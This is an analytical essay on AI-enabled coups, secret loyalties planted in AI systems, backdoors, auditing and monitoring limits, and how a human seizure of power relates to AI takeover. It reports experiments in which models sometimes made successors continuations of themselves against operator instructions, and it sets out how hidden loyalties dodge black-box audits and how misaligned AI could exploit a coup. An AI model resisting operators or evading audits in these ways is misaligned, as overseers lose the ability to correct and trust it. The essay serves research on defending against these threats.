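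Another obstacle is that weapons take time to build, however good the designs are. Forethought replies that the force can be small, since past coups needed only a few battalions, and that a company with enough general-purpose factories could convert them quickly. Hacking would avoid the need to build anything. But a company that doesn't yet have the factories must spend years hiring contractors and buying land in public view, while its government watches it grow. A head of state can skip this stage because the army already exists.

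Rival companies could provide another check. If several had equally good AI, one might detect hidden loyalties in another's AI or help the government defend its networks. This works best against secret loyalties and hacking, which both rely on one developer being far ahead. It does little against a flawed command structure, because five competing suppliers could each supply the army with robots that obey the president, and competition for the contract might make them more willing to do so. Many rivals also rent computers from the same few companies, which makes them less independent. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

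The objection that current AI is far from capable enough was stronger in April 2025 than it is now. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who had doubted in 2014 that one small project could outcompete the world, said that an out-of-control swarm of AI models might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He made the case in lectures that 80,000 Hours published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano is worried about AI acting for itself, but systems that could overthrow a government on their own could presumably also do it on someone's orders.

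His forecast depends on automated research speeding up a great deal, and the evidence for that is still incomplete. Some routes to power need much less progress. Surveillance and selective prosecution would benefit from AI that is only as good as a competent clerk, provided there is enough of it. Robot soldiers and a secret arms industry would be much harder to build. Doubts about AI's capabilities are therefore a stronger reason to discount the threat from company leaders than the threat from heads of state who already control the police and prosecutors.

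### The estimates of November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by a writer using the name nonplus, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment succeeds. Alignment here means that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points. Routes that involve a head of government account for between 12 and 15 points, more than half of the total. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company.

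The 23% is not the overall chance of this happening, because both conditions might fail. Suppose you think superintelligence this century is 80% likely, and that alignment would then have a 50% chance of success. The chance of reaching this outcome with aligned AI is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.092

or about 9%, of which the company-only routes make up about 3 points. This leaves out coups carried out with misaligned AI. Forethought thinks that a leader who mistook such systems for loyal ones might seize power and then lose it to them.

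The estimates are also about control of humanity's future, while the coup report is about seizing a single country. Seizing one country isn't enough to control humanity's future unless that country already dominates the rest. And an autocrat who overtook the democracies wouldn't need a coup, because he would already be in charge at home.

The figures come partly from the author's direct guesses and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Splitting a guess into smaller ones can expose an overlooked step, but it doesn't add data. The results can also be very sensitive to the probability given to each step. Six steps like those in Project Prometheus, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, have a combined chance of about 1.6%. If each step has a 70% chance, the combined chance is about 12%. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability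 that a president would centralise AI is 50% or 70%.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises seemingly precise probabilities of AI catastrophe more broadly, and urges readers to examine the pathways and assumptions behind them. There is little else to compare these estimates with. According to *extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, far too few people work on the subject, and most of the work comes from Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. Forethought's newsletter published the estimates, so they are not an independent check on its coup report. The estimates' author says the ranges are wide, and it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between 23% and, say, 10% or 40%.

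The ranking of the routes deserves more confidence than the numbers because you can assess the reasoning behind it. According to nonplus, a company's leader has to get past a government that can see the company becoming too powerful and stop it. A head of government doesn't face that obstacle. Someone who expects a very fast and well-hidden software explosion should give the company routes more weight than nonplus does, because the government might then not notice until it was too late.

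### Company leaders and heads of government

The leader of an AI company would have the strongest models first and could influence what they are trained to do. But he has no lawful authority over soldiers, and his firm depends on customers, suppliers and courts. A head of government can declare an emergency, classify the evidence and order the army to buy robots, but he probably can't build a leading model or tell whether someone has tampered with it.

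A partnership between a head of government and a company is especially dangerous because each could supply what the other lacks. The company would no longer have to hide from the state or build its own weapons. The head of government would get AI that his opponents in the legislature and the courts couldn't match. Most obstacles to a corporate coup are steps a government might take to stop it, so they disappear if the government's leader is taking part.

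Company leaders matter in more than 8 of the 23 points, because the 8 covers only leaders who act without a head of government. The partnership, one of the two largest routes, requires both a willing company and a willing politician.

A seizure of power therefore need not come from a lone company pulling ahead of the world. A company with a short lead could still help a president remove the checks on his power, because he would mainly need better AI systems than his domestic opponents. He might not need a lead at all if the army had already bought robots that obeyed him. A lead matters a great deal for the autocracy, but Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. To gain a lead, China would need to steal the best models, obtain more computing power or automate its research more successfully.

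Moving AI out of private hands wouldn't remove the danger either. In September 2026, CBS asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He answered that a single government could abuse it just as easily as a single company, according to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, and suggested some joint oversight by several democracies. He has an obvious interest in keeping his company, but Project Prometheus begins with the kind of government takeover he argued against.

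## AI systems secretly loyal to one person or group

In Project Prometheus, Dr Reeves could surround the White House with the army's robots only because nobody else knew they obeyed him. The Pentagon would have been unlikely to buy them if it had known. Anyone else without authority over an army would also have to hide that he had made its systems loyal to him.

### What makes a loyalty secret

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls the person or group that a loyal system serves its principal. Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, defines a secret loyalty as one that somebody has caused intentionally, that advances a particular principal's interests, and that nobody has disclosed.

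Suppose a hospital's scheduling assistant gives a minister's relatives the earliest appointments. If a programmer secretly trained it to do this, it has a secret loyalty. If it learned the pattern from old records because the clerks used to do the same, it has an unintended bias. If the hospital announces the rule, patients know about it and can object.

The principal can be a person, an organisation or an office. A system loyal to "the president" would serve whoever next held the office, so a president who meant to stay in power would want it to be loyal to him by name. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes three forms the loyalty might take. The system might work out what the principal wants and pursue it. It might do better work for the principal than for others, or drop its usual limits when it recognises the principal. Or it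 might think too highly of the principal and believe whatever the principal says, which would matter if it advised people investigating the principal.

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty is active, ranging from a system that responds to one signal chosen in advance to one that looks for opportunities in everything it does. Action breadth is how freely the system chooses what to do, from one fixed action to whatever it thinks would help. The table uses the hypothetical example of a ministry's AI assistant that is secretly loyal to a builder.

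| | Fixed action | Free choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| **Active in one situation** | When the ministry compares bids for a harbour, it ranks his firm first. | During the harbour tender, it does whatever helps him, such as drafting awkward questions for his rivals. |
| **Active all the time** | It leaves criticism of him out of every press summary. | It looks for chances to help him in all its work, and decides each time whether the gain is worth the risk of discovery. |

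The bottom right corner is the most useful to someone planning a coup, because he can't know years ahead what a constitutional crisis will look like and so can't specify what his systems should do in one. It is also the most demanding for the AI, which has to know who the principal is, what would help him, and who might be watching. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for somebody in this way, although models might gain them soon. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer had plenty of agency, but working hard at a task for a few days is easier than serving someone patiently and in secret for years.

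### Four hard cases

| Case | Did somebody intend it? | Does it serve a particular principal? | Is it undisclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model whose published rules put its maker's instructions first | Yes | Yes | No |
| A military system designed to obey its commander | Yes | Yes | No, if the army and its inspectors know |
| Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions | Apparently not | Arguably | xAI hadn't announced it, but users could see the searches |
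| An American model that a foreign state has secretly altered | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI companies publish documents, often called model specs, that describe how their models should behave and whose instructions come first. Kwon and colleagues treat a loyalty written into such a document as overt, and think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with it. Customers who dislike the ranking, for example, can buy a different model. But a true document can still mislead by hiding a second loyalty, as when it ranks "the company" first while the model has secretly been trained to obey the chief executive even against the board.

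A military system that obeys its commander whatever the law says has a singular loyalty, and the commander could use it for a coup even if that loyalty were known. But a legislature that had read the system's command rules could refuse to fund it. Whether a military system's loyalty is secret is harder to judge, because so much about weapons is classified. Kwon and colleagues ask whether operators, auditors and users know about the loyalty, so a robot whose rules independent inspectors have checked isn't secretly loyal just because the public has never seen them. If only the commander's own staff know about the loyalty, it is hard to call it disclosed.

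In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes checked statements by Musk, who owns the company, before it answered controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok searched for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". But for another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it gave a long comparison of both sides.

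Willison found nothing about Musk in Grok's system prompt, which told it to look for sources representing all parties. His best guess was that Grok often turned to the owner's views when asked for an opinion because it had information about who built it and who owned the company. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later, saying that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction to answer from independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI also wrote that the behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself.

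xAI disowned the behaviour, in effect calling it unintended, and Willison also thought it was probably unintended. Outsiders had little evidence to check this against, because xAI had not published the usual system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but a model can pass such tests and still favour its owner.

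Grok 4 was not secretly loyal by Forethought's definition, because nobody seems to have intended it to be. In the summary of their paper, Kwon and colleagues describe a secretly loyal model less strictly, by what it does and without mentioning intention. They also cite a deployed model that consulted one person's views as a reason to take the threat seriously. That case shows that a widely used model can defer to one person without its users being warned, but it doesn't show that anybody planted a loyalty. The earlier Grok 3 instruction that protected Musk and Donald Trump from critical sources comes closer to Forethought's definition, although it was very narrow. Somebody wrote it on purpose, it favoured two particular people, and xAI didn't announce it.

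*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an accidental loyalty is less dangerous than a planted one because it doesn't come with an executive who is trying to seize power. An executive who finds an accidental loyalty is more likely to report it than to use it. But if accidental loyalties are common, an executive caught planting one could more easily claim that it arose by accident.

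The clearest case of a secret loyalty is one planted by a foreign state. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in 2028 Chinese intelligence tampers with an American coding agent, which then leaves flaws in the software of banks and government agencies. The developer discovers this nine months later, when nobody can tell which recent software is safe. Because the developer is a victim, its managers, auditors and government all want to find the tampering. If the agent were secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive instead, the person who could order a search would benefit from not having one.

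### Backdoors, loyalties and scheming

The coding agent in that story has what security researchers call a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular signal. The attacker chooses the signal and the response in advance. With a broad secret loyalty, as Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker supplies only a goal and the model works out how to pursue it. Such a model needs no signal, and it may help in ways the attacker hasn't thought of.

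A secret loyalty with one fixed trigger and one fixed action is a backdoor that serves a particular person or group. As the system gets more freedom, its loyalty becomes less like a backdoor, and methods for finding one stop working for the other. For example, Microsoft announced a backdoor scanner in February 2026 that searches a model for memorised pieces of the tampered training data and for the unusual internal patterns that trigger phrases produce. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it works best on backdoors where a trigger leads to a predictable output. A system that decides for itself when to act on its loyalty has no trigger phrase for the scanner to detect.

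Kwon suggests looking for other signs of secret loyalty. A loyal model must somehow represent its principal as special, and researchers might detect this by studying its internal workings or by testing whether it treats actions that help the principal differently from actions that harm them. The model must also keep evaluating whether to act, and that evaluation might be detectable even when it decides the risk is too high and does nothing wrong. These are research proposals, and nobody has yet shown that they work on a capable model.

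A misaligned scheming system, like a secretly loyal one, hides a goal and waits for a chance to act on it. The two usually differ in how they got the goal and whom it serves. Someone usually plants a secret loyalty on purpose to benefit a person or group, whereas a schemer's goal usually arises unintentionally and benefits no one. Either difference can occur without the other. An extremist could train a model to hold his ideology without making it loyal to any person or group, and a badly designed reward could accidentally make a model loyal to the chief executive.

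| | Ordinary backdoor | Broad secret loyalty | Misaligned scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the hidden behaviour | An attacker | An attacker | Accidents of training |
| When the system acts | When it meets the signal | When it judges that it can help the principal | When it judges that it can advance its own goal |
| Human allies | The attacker | The principal and his organisation | Probably none, unless it deceives or pays them |
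| What investigators can look for | The signal, and signs of tampering | Favouritism towards likely principals, and signs of tampering | A goal that could be almost anything |

A powerful human ally makes a big difference to what an AI system can do. A paperclip maximiser has to trick or pay everyone it needs, whereas a system loyal to a chief executive can suggest actions he already has the authority to take, such as approving its budget, giving it access and dismissing an employee who complains. Loyalty also limits what the system would do. It would not kill everyone, because the executive has to stay alive and probably cares about his family and reputation.

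A system that takes instructions from the principal also needs some way to recognise him. Investigators could exploit that by impersonating him and seeing whether the system behaves differently.

### Fewer people to notice

Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive's obedient AI makes the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on. This works only if automation removes the people who would notice, the loyalty survives from one generation to the next, and auditors cannot find it.

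People in AI companies already see very little of what their AI agents do, according to figures collected for Apollo Research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce between 50 million and 100 million a week, of which people read at most about one in a million. At OpenAI, the monitoring escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the coding agents' transcripts for review.

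These numbers are less alarming than they look, because people read the cases that the monitors rate as most suspicious rather than a random sample. The share is low mostly because the volume is enormous. The more important questions are whether the monitors would detect a secret loyalty, and whether someone senior could change them so that they wouldn't.

People also still make the biggest decisions. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies had automated direction-setting and the approval of major steps, such as releasing a model, less than any other part of AI research. A plotter in late 2026 would therefore still have had to get past colleagues. But this authority belongs to chief executives, chief scientists, and safety officers and committees. If their jobs are automated last, many of the people who could expose a plot will be gone while those best placed to start one remain.

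### Whether auditors could find it

A company has the complete model, its training data and the records of how it was made, while an outside auditor may have no more access than a customer. Even Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider can't use it on a model the company keeps to itself. If the company is also far ahead in AI, it can use better AI to disguise its work than the auditors can use to detect it.

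*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that small proof-of-concept models with a secret loyalty passed some audits in which the auditors could question the models but couldn't look inside them. The models were far smaller than those the leading companies sell, and their loyalty was narrow, to one politician under limited conditions. The auditors did better when they knew whom the models were loyal to, but they still missed most cases. Monitoring the training data did find planted examples. The experiment is good evidence against relying on questioning alone, and Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors probably also need to monitor the data and examine the model's internals. It provides little evidence about whether a broad loyalty in a leading model would escape an auditor with full access.

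Auditors did better in an earlier exercise, where they worked out a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had put it there. But Pistillo and colleagues cite recent cases in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

An insider who knows which tests the auditors will run has a further advantage, because he can keep changing the model until it passes them. Accidental misalignment doesn't adapt to the auditors' plans. The worry about weak auditors is well founded, but companies can choose to reduce part of the weakness by sharing data and records, as Anthropic did when it gave METR internal data for eleven weeks in 2026. Giving auditors an AI as good as the company's own is harder, because the company would also have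 to let them check that AI for the same loyalty.

Dave Banerjee argued in May 2026 that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment because defenders have several structural advantages. He expects a plotter to use automated AI researchers for the technical work, and the plotter would at some point have to tell them the goal in fairly plain language that is hard to disguise. A company could therefore look for plots by monitoring what people ask its AI to do, which is much easier than understanding everything the AI does.

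This is a good argument against a rogue employee, though it is weaker against a chief executive. If the executive has arranged unmonitored access for himself, as Forethought fears, nobody will read the message. The advantage exists only if the company records everybody's instructions and keeps the records where he can't delete them.

Banerjee also observes that a loyalty planted at one company is unlikely to exist at the others. A government could have models from three companies check each other's work, and the two without the loyalty might expose the third. Misalignment, by contrast, could affect all three models because the companies train them in similar ways. But cross-checking requires models of similar ability, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead. In that case cross-checking would fail, and a loyalty planted at the leading company would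 be most valuable.

He also argues that the number of plausible principals is limited. He counts about 25 who deserve close attention, mostly senior officials and AI company leaders, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. An auditor can test for loyalty to each of them by name, whereas a misaligned model's goal could be almost anything.

Such a list is useful, but the tests have to be accurate. If a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent names, a list of 25 will usually produce no false alarms, while a list of 2,000 will produce about 20, each of which takes work to resolve. Kwon, who makes the same point about a limited list, warns that checking one name means comparing a model's behaviour in many situations and separating systematic favouritism from noise.

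People who plant secret loyalties can also be deterred, because they could lose their careers and freedom. Deterrence is weaker against a foreign spy, and weaker still against a president who appoints the prosecutors. If investigators trace a loyalty to an employee, the company can dismiss that person and retrain the model with some confidence that the problem is gone. It would have less confidence if the model had become misaligned by accident, because the same training might well produce another misaligned model.

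Banerjee's last argument is that defenders could plant loyalties in test models, study the traces this leaves, and look for the same traces in other models. He calls this a weak claim because it shows only that such traces might exist. Plotters also face a natural obstacle, because they have to give the system exactly the goal they want and be confident that it worked. If alignment turns out to be very hard, they may fail at it too.

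These advantages are good reason to think secret loyalties are easier to find than accidental misalignment, provided someone independent is looking for them. Banerjee is not confident that the leading companies have the monitoring and security this requires, and he expects the risk to become serious within a few years.

### Whether a loyalty would pass to the next generation

A model secretly made loyal to someone today probably won't be the one running an army in five years. Kwon argues that the loyalty therefore has to spread to later models to be catastrophic, and sees this as an opportunity for defenders. A loyal model could favour the person it serves in many small ways, but it can pass on its loyalty only by influencing how its successor is made. The company can guard the training data, design decisions and instructions that shape the new model, but this works only if the AI it uses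 to guard them isn't already loyal to the same person.

A secret loyalty also has to pass from each generation of AI systems to the next. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each new generation, its chance of surviving five is about 59%, and ten about 35%. Developers might remove it by accident when they change their methods. A capable system might notice the loss and restore the loyalty, but it would need a good deal of skill and freedom to do so.

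Training data can pass some traits from one model to another. In a 2025 experiment described in Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce training data that didn't mention them. A second model trained on the data named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. This worked only between similar models, but according to Kwon, a later experiment passed on a preference for the United Kingdom between models from different families. He considers such a preference to be far from a strategic loyalty.

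*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) more directly addresses what a model would do with influence over its successor. In test scenarios, the original models handed the successor over to the operator 96% of the time and made it a continuation of themselves 4% of the time. Some versions with further training made it their continuation about half the time, even though the operator had told them not to. However, these models were passing on their idea of what they were, not loyalty to a person.

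*RSI Control* (Zhou and Sehwag, 2026) is the nearest test of inheritance. It found that leading models, when instructed to, could sometimes plant an unwanted trait in a successor without damaging their assigned work. The successors were small, and the traits were mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Goals that the successor had to act on in new situations were the hardest to plant, succeeding in 20% of runs. This is evidence that a model can follow an order to tamper with its successor, which is what the chief executive in Forethought's scenario would need. Some successors also learned to act on a rule about how the model after them should be trained, so a planted goal can extend to the training of a further generation. But the researchers chose that rule, and it concerned training data, not loyalty to a person.

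No one has published an experiment in which a broad loyalty passed unaided from one generation of models to the next. Nor has anyone demonstrated a leading model that serves a principal across all its work, chooses its own actions and goes undetected by auditors with full access. Both would be hard to study safely, and the lack of published examples as of 2026 may mean that they are hard to achieve, or only that few people have tried.

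The missing experiment matters more for some plotters than for others. A foreign spy or a dismissed employee might get only one chance to tamper with a model, and would then need the loyalty to survive by itself. A chief executive who still runs the company can repeat the order each time his systems build a new model, so he doesn't need the loyalty to survive by itself.

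## What a human seizure of power and an AI takeover have in common

A chief executive who trains his company's models to hide their loyalty to him ends up with models that are good at hiding things. If they have a goal he doesn't know about, the coup he is planning may turn out to be an AI takeover, and the two could look the same to everyone, including him, until the end.

### The two threat models

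In April 2025, in a forum post about Forethought's coup report, Davidson reduced each danger to three steps.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

The two arguments differ at step 2, on whose goals the powerful systems serve. Step 3 could look much the same in both. The systems might hack the army's networks, take over its robots, or persuade officers that everyone else has already given in, and a soldier on the ground couldn't tell whether a human or an AI was behind the takeover. Davidson suggests working out coup scenarios in detail to make AI takeover scenarios more concrete, since there is a large literature on coups.

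A human coup and an AI takeover would also face some of the same obstacles. Davidson told AXRP host Daniel Filan (2025) that a general-purpose model probably won't control an army's drones directly. An automated army would use hundreds of specialised systems, and a company plotting a coup would have to design them so that it ultimately controlled them all. Military contractors might review the designs with their own engineers or weaker AI, and the army would already be looking for Chinese sabotage. Davidson thinks the scheme might turn out to be impossible. A misaligned model trying to take control of the army would have to get similar designs past the same reviewers.

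The plotters start from very different positions, however. A president can openly demand obedient robots as commander-in-chief. A misaligned AI has to hide its aims from the start. A company leader is in between, because he has authority over the models but must conceal what he has done to them. Davidson points out that investigators with a better test could examine a stored copy of a model years later and discover what its maker had done. They could discover a misaligned model's aims in the same way, unless the model had managed to delete the copy.

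The two arguments also differ in which steps are doubtful. Step 2 of the coup argument is easy to accept, because a few executives already control the strongest models. It is uncertain whether any of them would do something as drastic as planting a secret loyalty, and whether it would work. In the argument for AI takeover, people disagree most about step 2, because nobody knows how often training will produce a system that wants power. If training does produce one, that system will already have a motive to take over.

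Davidson guessed that an AI-enabled coup in the United States had about a 10% chance of happening, and gave roughly the same figure for AI takeover. He called the number "very made up" and reached it by supposing that most of the conditions for a coup are likely and that perhaps two steps have a 40% chance each. Those two steps alone give 16%. He added that the true figure might be higher because a company and a head of state are separate routes to a coup.

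### Four responses to one order

If a president who has lost an election orders the army's robots to close parliament, the robots' response will depend on what their developers trained them to do and on whether the training worked.

| The robots are | What they do | Who ends up with power | Did alignment succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal to the president | Close parliament and keep it closed | The president | Yes, in the sense that they do what their controller wants |
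| Misaligned, but seemingly loyal | Close parliament, and later stop obeying | The president for a while, then the AI | No |
| Unwilling to carry out illegitimate orders | Refuse | Whoever the law says, in this case the winner of the election | Yes, if their developers wanted them to put the law first |
| Free to act on good values of their own | Whatever they think is best, which might include governing | Possibly the AI | Yes as to values, no if alignment has to include human control |

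Filan remarked that the technology behind a coup by loyal robots is simply alignment, so technical progress on alignment would not prevent one. Davidson answered that such progress might not make a coup much more likely either, because a president can start one with robots that only seem loyal. He granted, however, that if everybody knew alignment was unsolved, a sensible president would not arm the robots, so a widely known solution would remove a reason for caution. This is a large exception, because people who work on alignment hope to produce systems that everybody has good reason to trust.

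If the robots only seem loyal, the coup succeeds and the president believes he has won. Davidson notes that people who worry about misalignment mostly have in mind AI that appears aligned but isn't. It may be hard to say when power passes to such an AI. Finnveden imagines AI systems that are almost certain to win eventually but keep the human leader for now because he is convenient in international politics. He signs the decrees and thinks he is in charge. If power belongs to whoever would win a disagreement, he lost it on the day of the coup, though he might not find out for years.

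Filan hoped that the risk of an AI takeover would deter people from plotting a coup. A company that gives a model a secret loyalty has shown that models can pursue hidden goals, so its leader ought to wonder whether the model has another one. Filan supposed that the leader is 95% sure it doesn't. That leaves a one-in-20 chance of bringing about an AI takeover, which is a lot to risk for a coup when people who run AI companies already seem to have comfortable lives.

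Davidson was not convinced, because a model trained to pass particular tests has shown only that it can pass them, and the company could keep better tests that the model has never seen. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before a model can scheme by itself. A million AI researchers can work out how to hide a loyalty and teach the model to do it, whereas a scheming model would have to work out what situation it is in and pass every test without practice. The company may also have already accepted some risk by releasing the model. If it tolerated a 5% chance of misalignment for ordinary business, the plot might not raise that chance much.

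Filan replied that the plot also involves getting the model into armies and ministries faster than the company otherwise would. Davidson had not considered this, and he agreed that a leader worried enough about misalignment to keep his AI out of the army would also be reluctant to use it for a coup. The deterrent therefore works best on cautious leaders, because someone who was going to deploy his systems everywhere anyway has little extra to fear.

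Robots that refuse to join the coup prevent it, and neither the president nor the AI gains power. Whether that is a good result depends on the law. Filan said he was only 90% sure the United States Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but not an air force. He called this a silly example, but a robot may have to settle a more serious legal question in minutes. He also pointed out that the United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, which an army that never broke the law would have stopped.

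Davidson conceded that even a nuanced version of legal obedience might lock in too much. Suppose California declared independence illegally, but with the support of most Americans. Nobody knows what soldiers would do today. An automated army's training would determine what it did, even if nobody had thought about the question. One possible rule is to follow whatever the Supreme Court would decide if its judges ruled in good faith. The good-faith condition is meant to stop judges who had joined a plot from ordering the robots to help. The rule would not help in a country whose laws already give one man all the power, because robots that refuse illegal orders would protect him from everyone else.

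A reader of Davidson's April post worried more about an AI with values of its own than about an obedient one. Many people will disagree with an AI that has firm views about what is good, and it may decide it has to take over to get anything done. If its values then prove mistaken, nobody can change them. The reader concluded that people should insist on an AI they can still adjust, even though such an AI can be used for a coup.

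Another reply in Forethought's comment thread argued that the two kinds are hard to separate. Training a model to refuse to help with a bomb or a coup already gives it something like values. As the model gets smarter and has to resist more elaborate misuse, those values have to cover more situations. The robots that refused to close parliament would also need these broader values.

In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, which Davidson first posted in January 2025, one reader described a compromise in which an AI would govern for a fixed term and people could then replace it. The reader asked Claude whether a stronger version of itself would accept such a role. Claude replied that it would be very hesitant, would accept only to prevent a catastrophe, and would try to make itself unnecessary, which is what either a well-meaning or a scheming guardian would say.

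If developers give an AI good values and mean it to govern, its takeover would still have a good deal in common with a human seizure of power. Everyone else would live under values that a small team chose, even if no human gave any orders afterwards. It's not obvious what to call such a takeover. The AI isn't misaligned, because it has the goals its developers intended, and it isn't acting against the will of all humans, because it has the developers' support.

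### Why a shared cause does not make one risk

Superhuman AI could lead to either kind of takeover, but their probabilities can move in opposite directions. Let *a* be the probability that alignment succeeds, meaning that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Suppose, for illustration, that AI takeover follows half of the failures and extreme concentration of power follows 23% of the successes. The first figure is invented, and the second is nonplus's rough guess.

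AI takeover = (1 − *a*) × 0.5

Extreme concentration = *a* × 0.23

| Chance that alignment succeeds | AI takeover | Extreme concentration | Total | Share from concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 | About a third |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.31 | About half |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 | About four fifths |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | All of it |

Raising the chance that alignment succeeds from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts the risk of AI takeover by two thirds, but the total risk falls only from 0.31 to 0.26 because the risk of a human seizure of power rises. Each 10-point increase in the chance of success lowers the first risk by 5 points and raises the second by 2.3. The total alone doesn't show that the larger risk changes from AI takeover when the chance of success is 0.5 to a human seizure of power when it is 0.9.

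The shared cause still matters. If something made superhuman AI less dangerous in general, cutting both the 0.5 and the 0.23 by a fifth, the total would also fall by a fifth, whatever the value of *a*.

The illustration treats alignment as a yes or no and leaves out AI that takes over with good values. A coup that ends with misaligned AI in power counts as an AI takeover, because alignment failed. The 0.5 is also fixed, although a coup attempt might raise it.

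### Whether a coup attempt would help a misaligned AI

A reader replying to Davidson's April post argued that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity, which would make preventing coups a mistake. The argument assumes that a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and that it would end much of the race between companies, which is a large part of why AI takeover is likely. Another reader calculated that if an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future and a human takeover destroys a tenth of it, the human takeover is the better bet whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%.

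Finnveden objected that a coup attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power. The plotter has to rely on the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily have people monitor it, because most people oppose what he is doing. A misaligned AI would probably keep the power, so human coups would succeed mostly in futures where alignment was going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. In most of those futures, nobody would have taken over without the coup.

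The table's invented figures show how much this matters. If alignment has a 0.7 chance of succeeding and nobody attempts a coup, misaligned AI takes over in 15% of cases. A second scenario assumes that somebody attempts a coup in every case, and that it succeeds unless the AI keeps the power for itself.

| | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of human takeover | Average loss of future value |
|---|---|---|---|
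| No coup attempt | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| The coup prevents AI takeover | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| Misaligned AI always exploits the coup | 30% | 70% | 37% |

The last figure is 30% plus a tenth of 70%. The argument for welcoming a human takeover depends on the middle row, which assumes, without explaining how, that the coup works even though the AI used to carry it out is misaligned 30% of the time.

Others in the thread thought Finnveden was too optimistic about what happens after a successful coup. They argued that a misaligned AI that had used a human leader to take over the United States might keep using him until it had taken over other countries too. A coup would also show that the world had neglected fairly basic precautions, making it more likely that alignment had been neglected too. And countries could keep competing recklessly. Finnveden answered that a country with a big lead and AI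 good enough for a coup could probably soon end the international race as well. He accepted that this wouldn't hold if the race was close.

A longer reply in Forethought's thread lists what someone plotting to seize power would probably do. He would train his AI to hide its loyalty and pass every audit, deploy it quickly without safeguards, get one company's systems into the army, and follow plans from an AI adviser without fully understanding them or having anyone else check them. These steps would also greatly help a misaligned AI take over. The AI might even start the process by offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence through each of them, which the reply compares to the conquistadors' strategy of divide and rule.

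The objection is strongest for the coups that need the most AI. In those, the plotter succeeds by removing people who might refuse to help, and those same people might have noticed that something was wrong with the AI. The objection is weaker for a president who uses ordinary models to audit his opponents' taxes while human officials still run the police, because he gives the AI little power.

It's less clear that using an AI to plot a coup makes the AI misaligned. Davidson told Filan that secret-loyalty training teaches a model frightening skills but doesn't obviously give it goals its trainer didn't want. Even if he is right, the training would make an already misaligned model better at deceiving people. A coup attempt can therefore raise the chance of AI takeover without making any system misaligned.

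### Which outcome would be worse

The supposition that human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover was only for the sake of argument. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) himself argues that a person using AI to take over the world could be worse than an AI doing so for itself.

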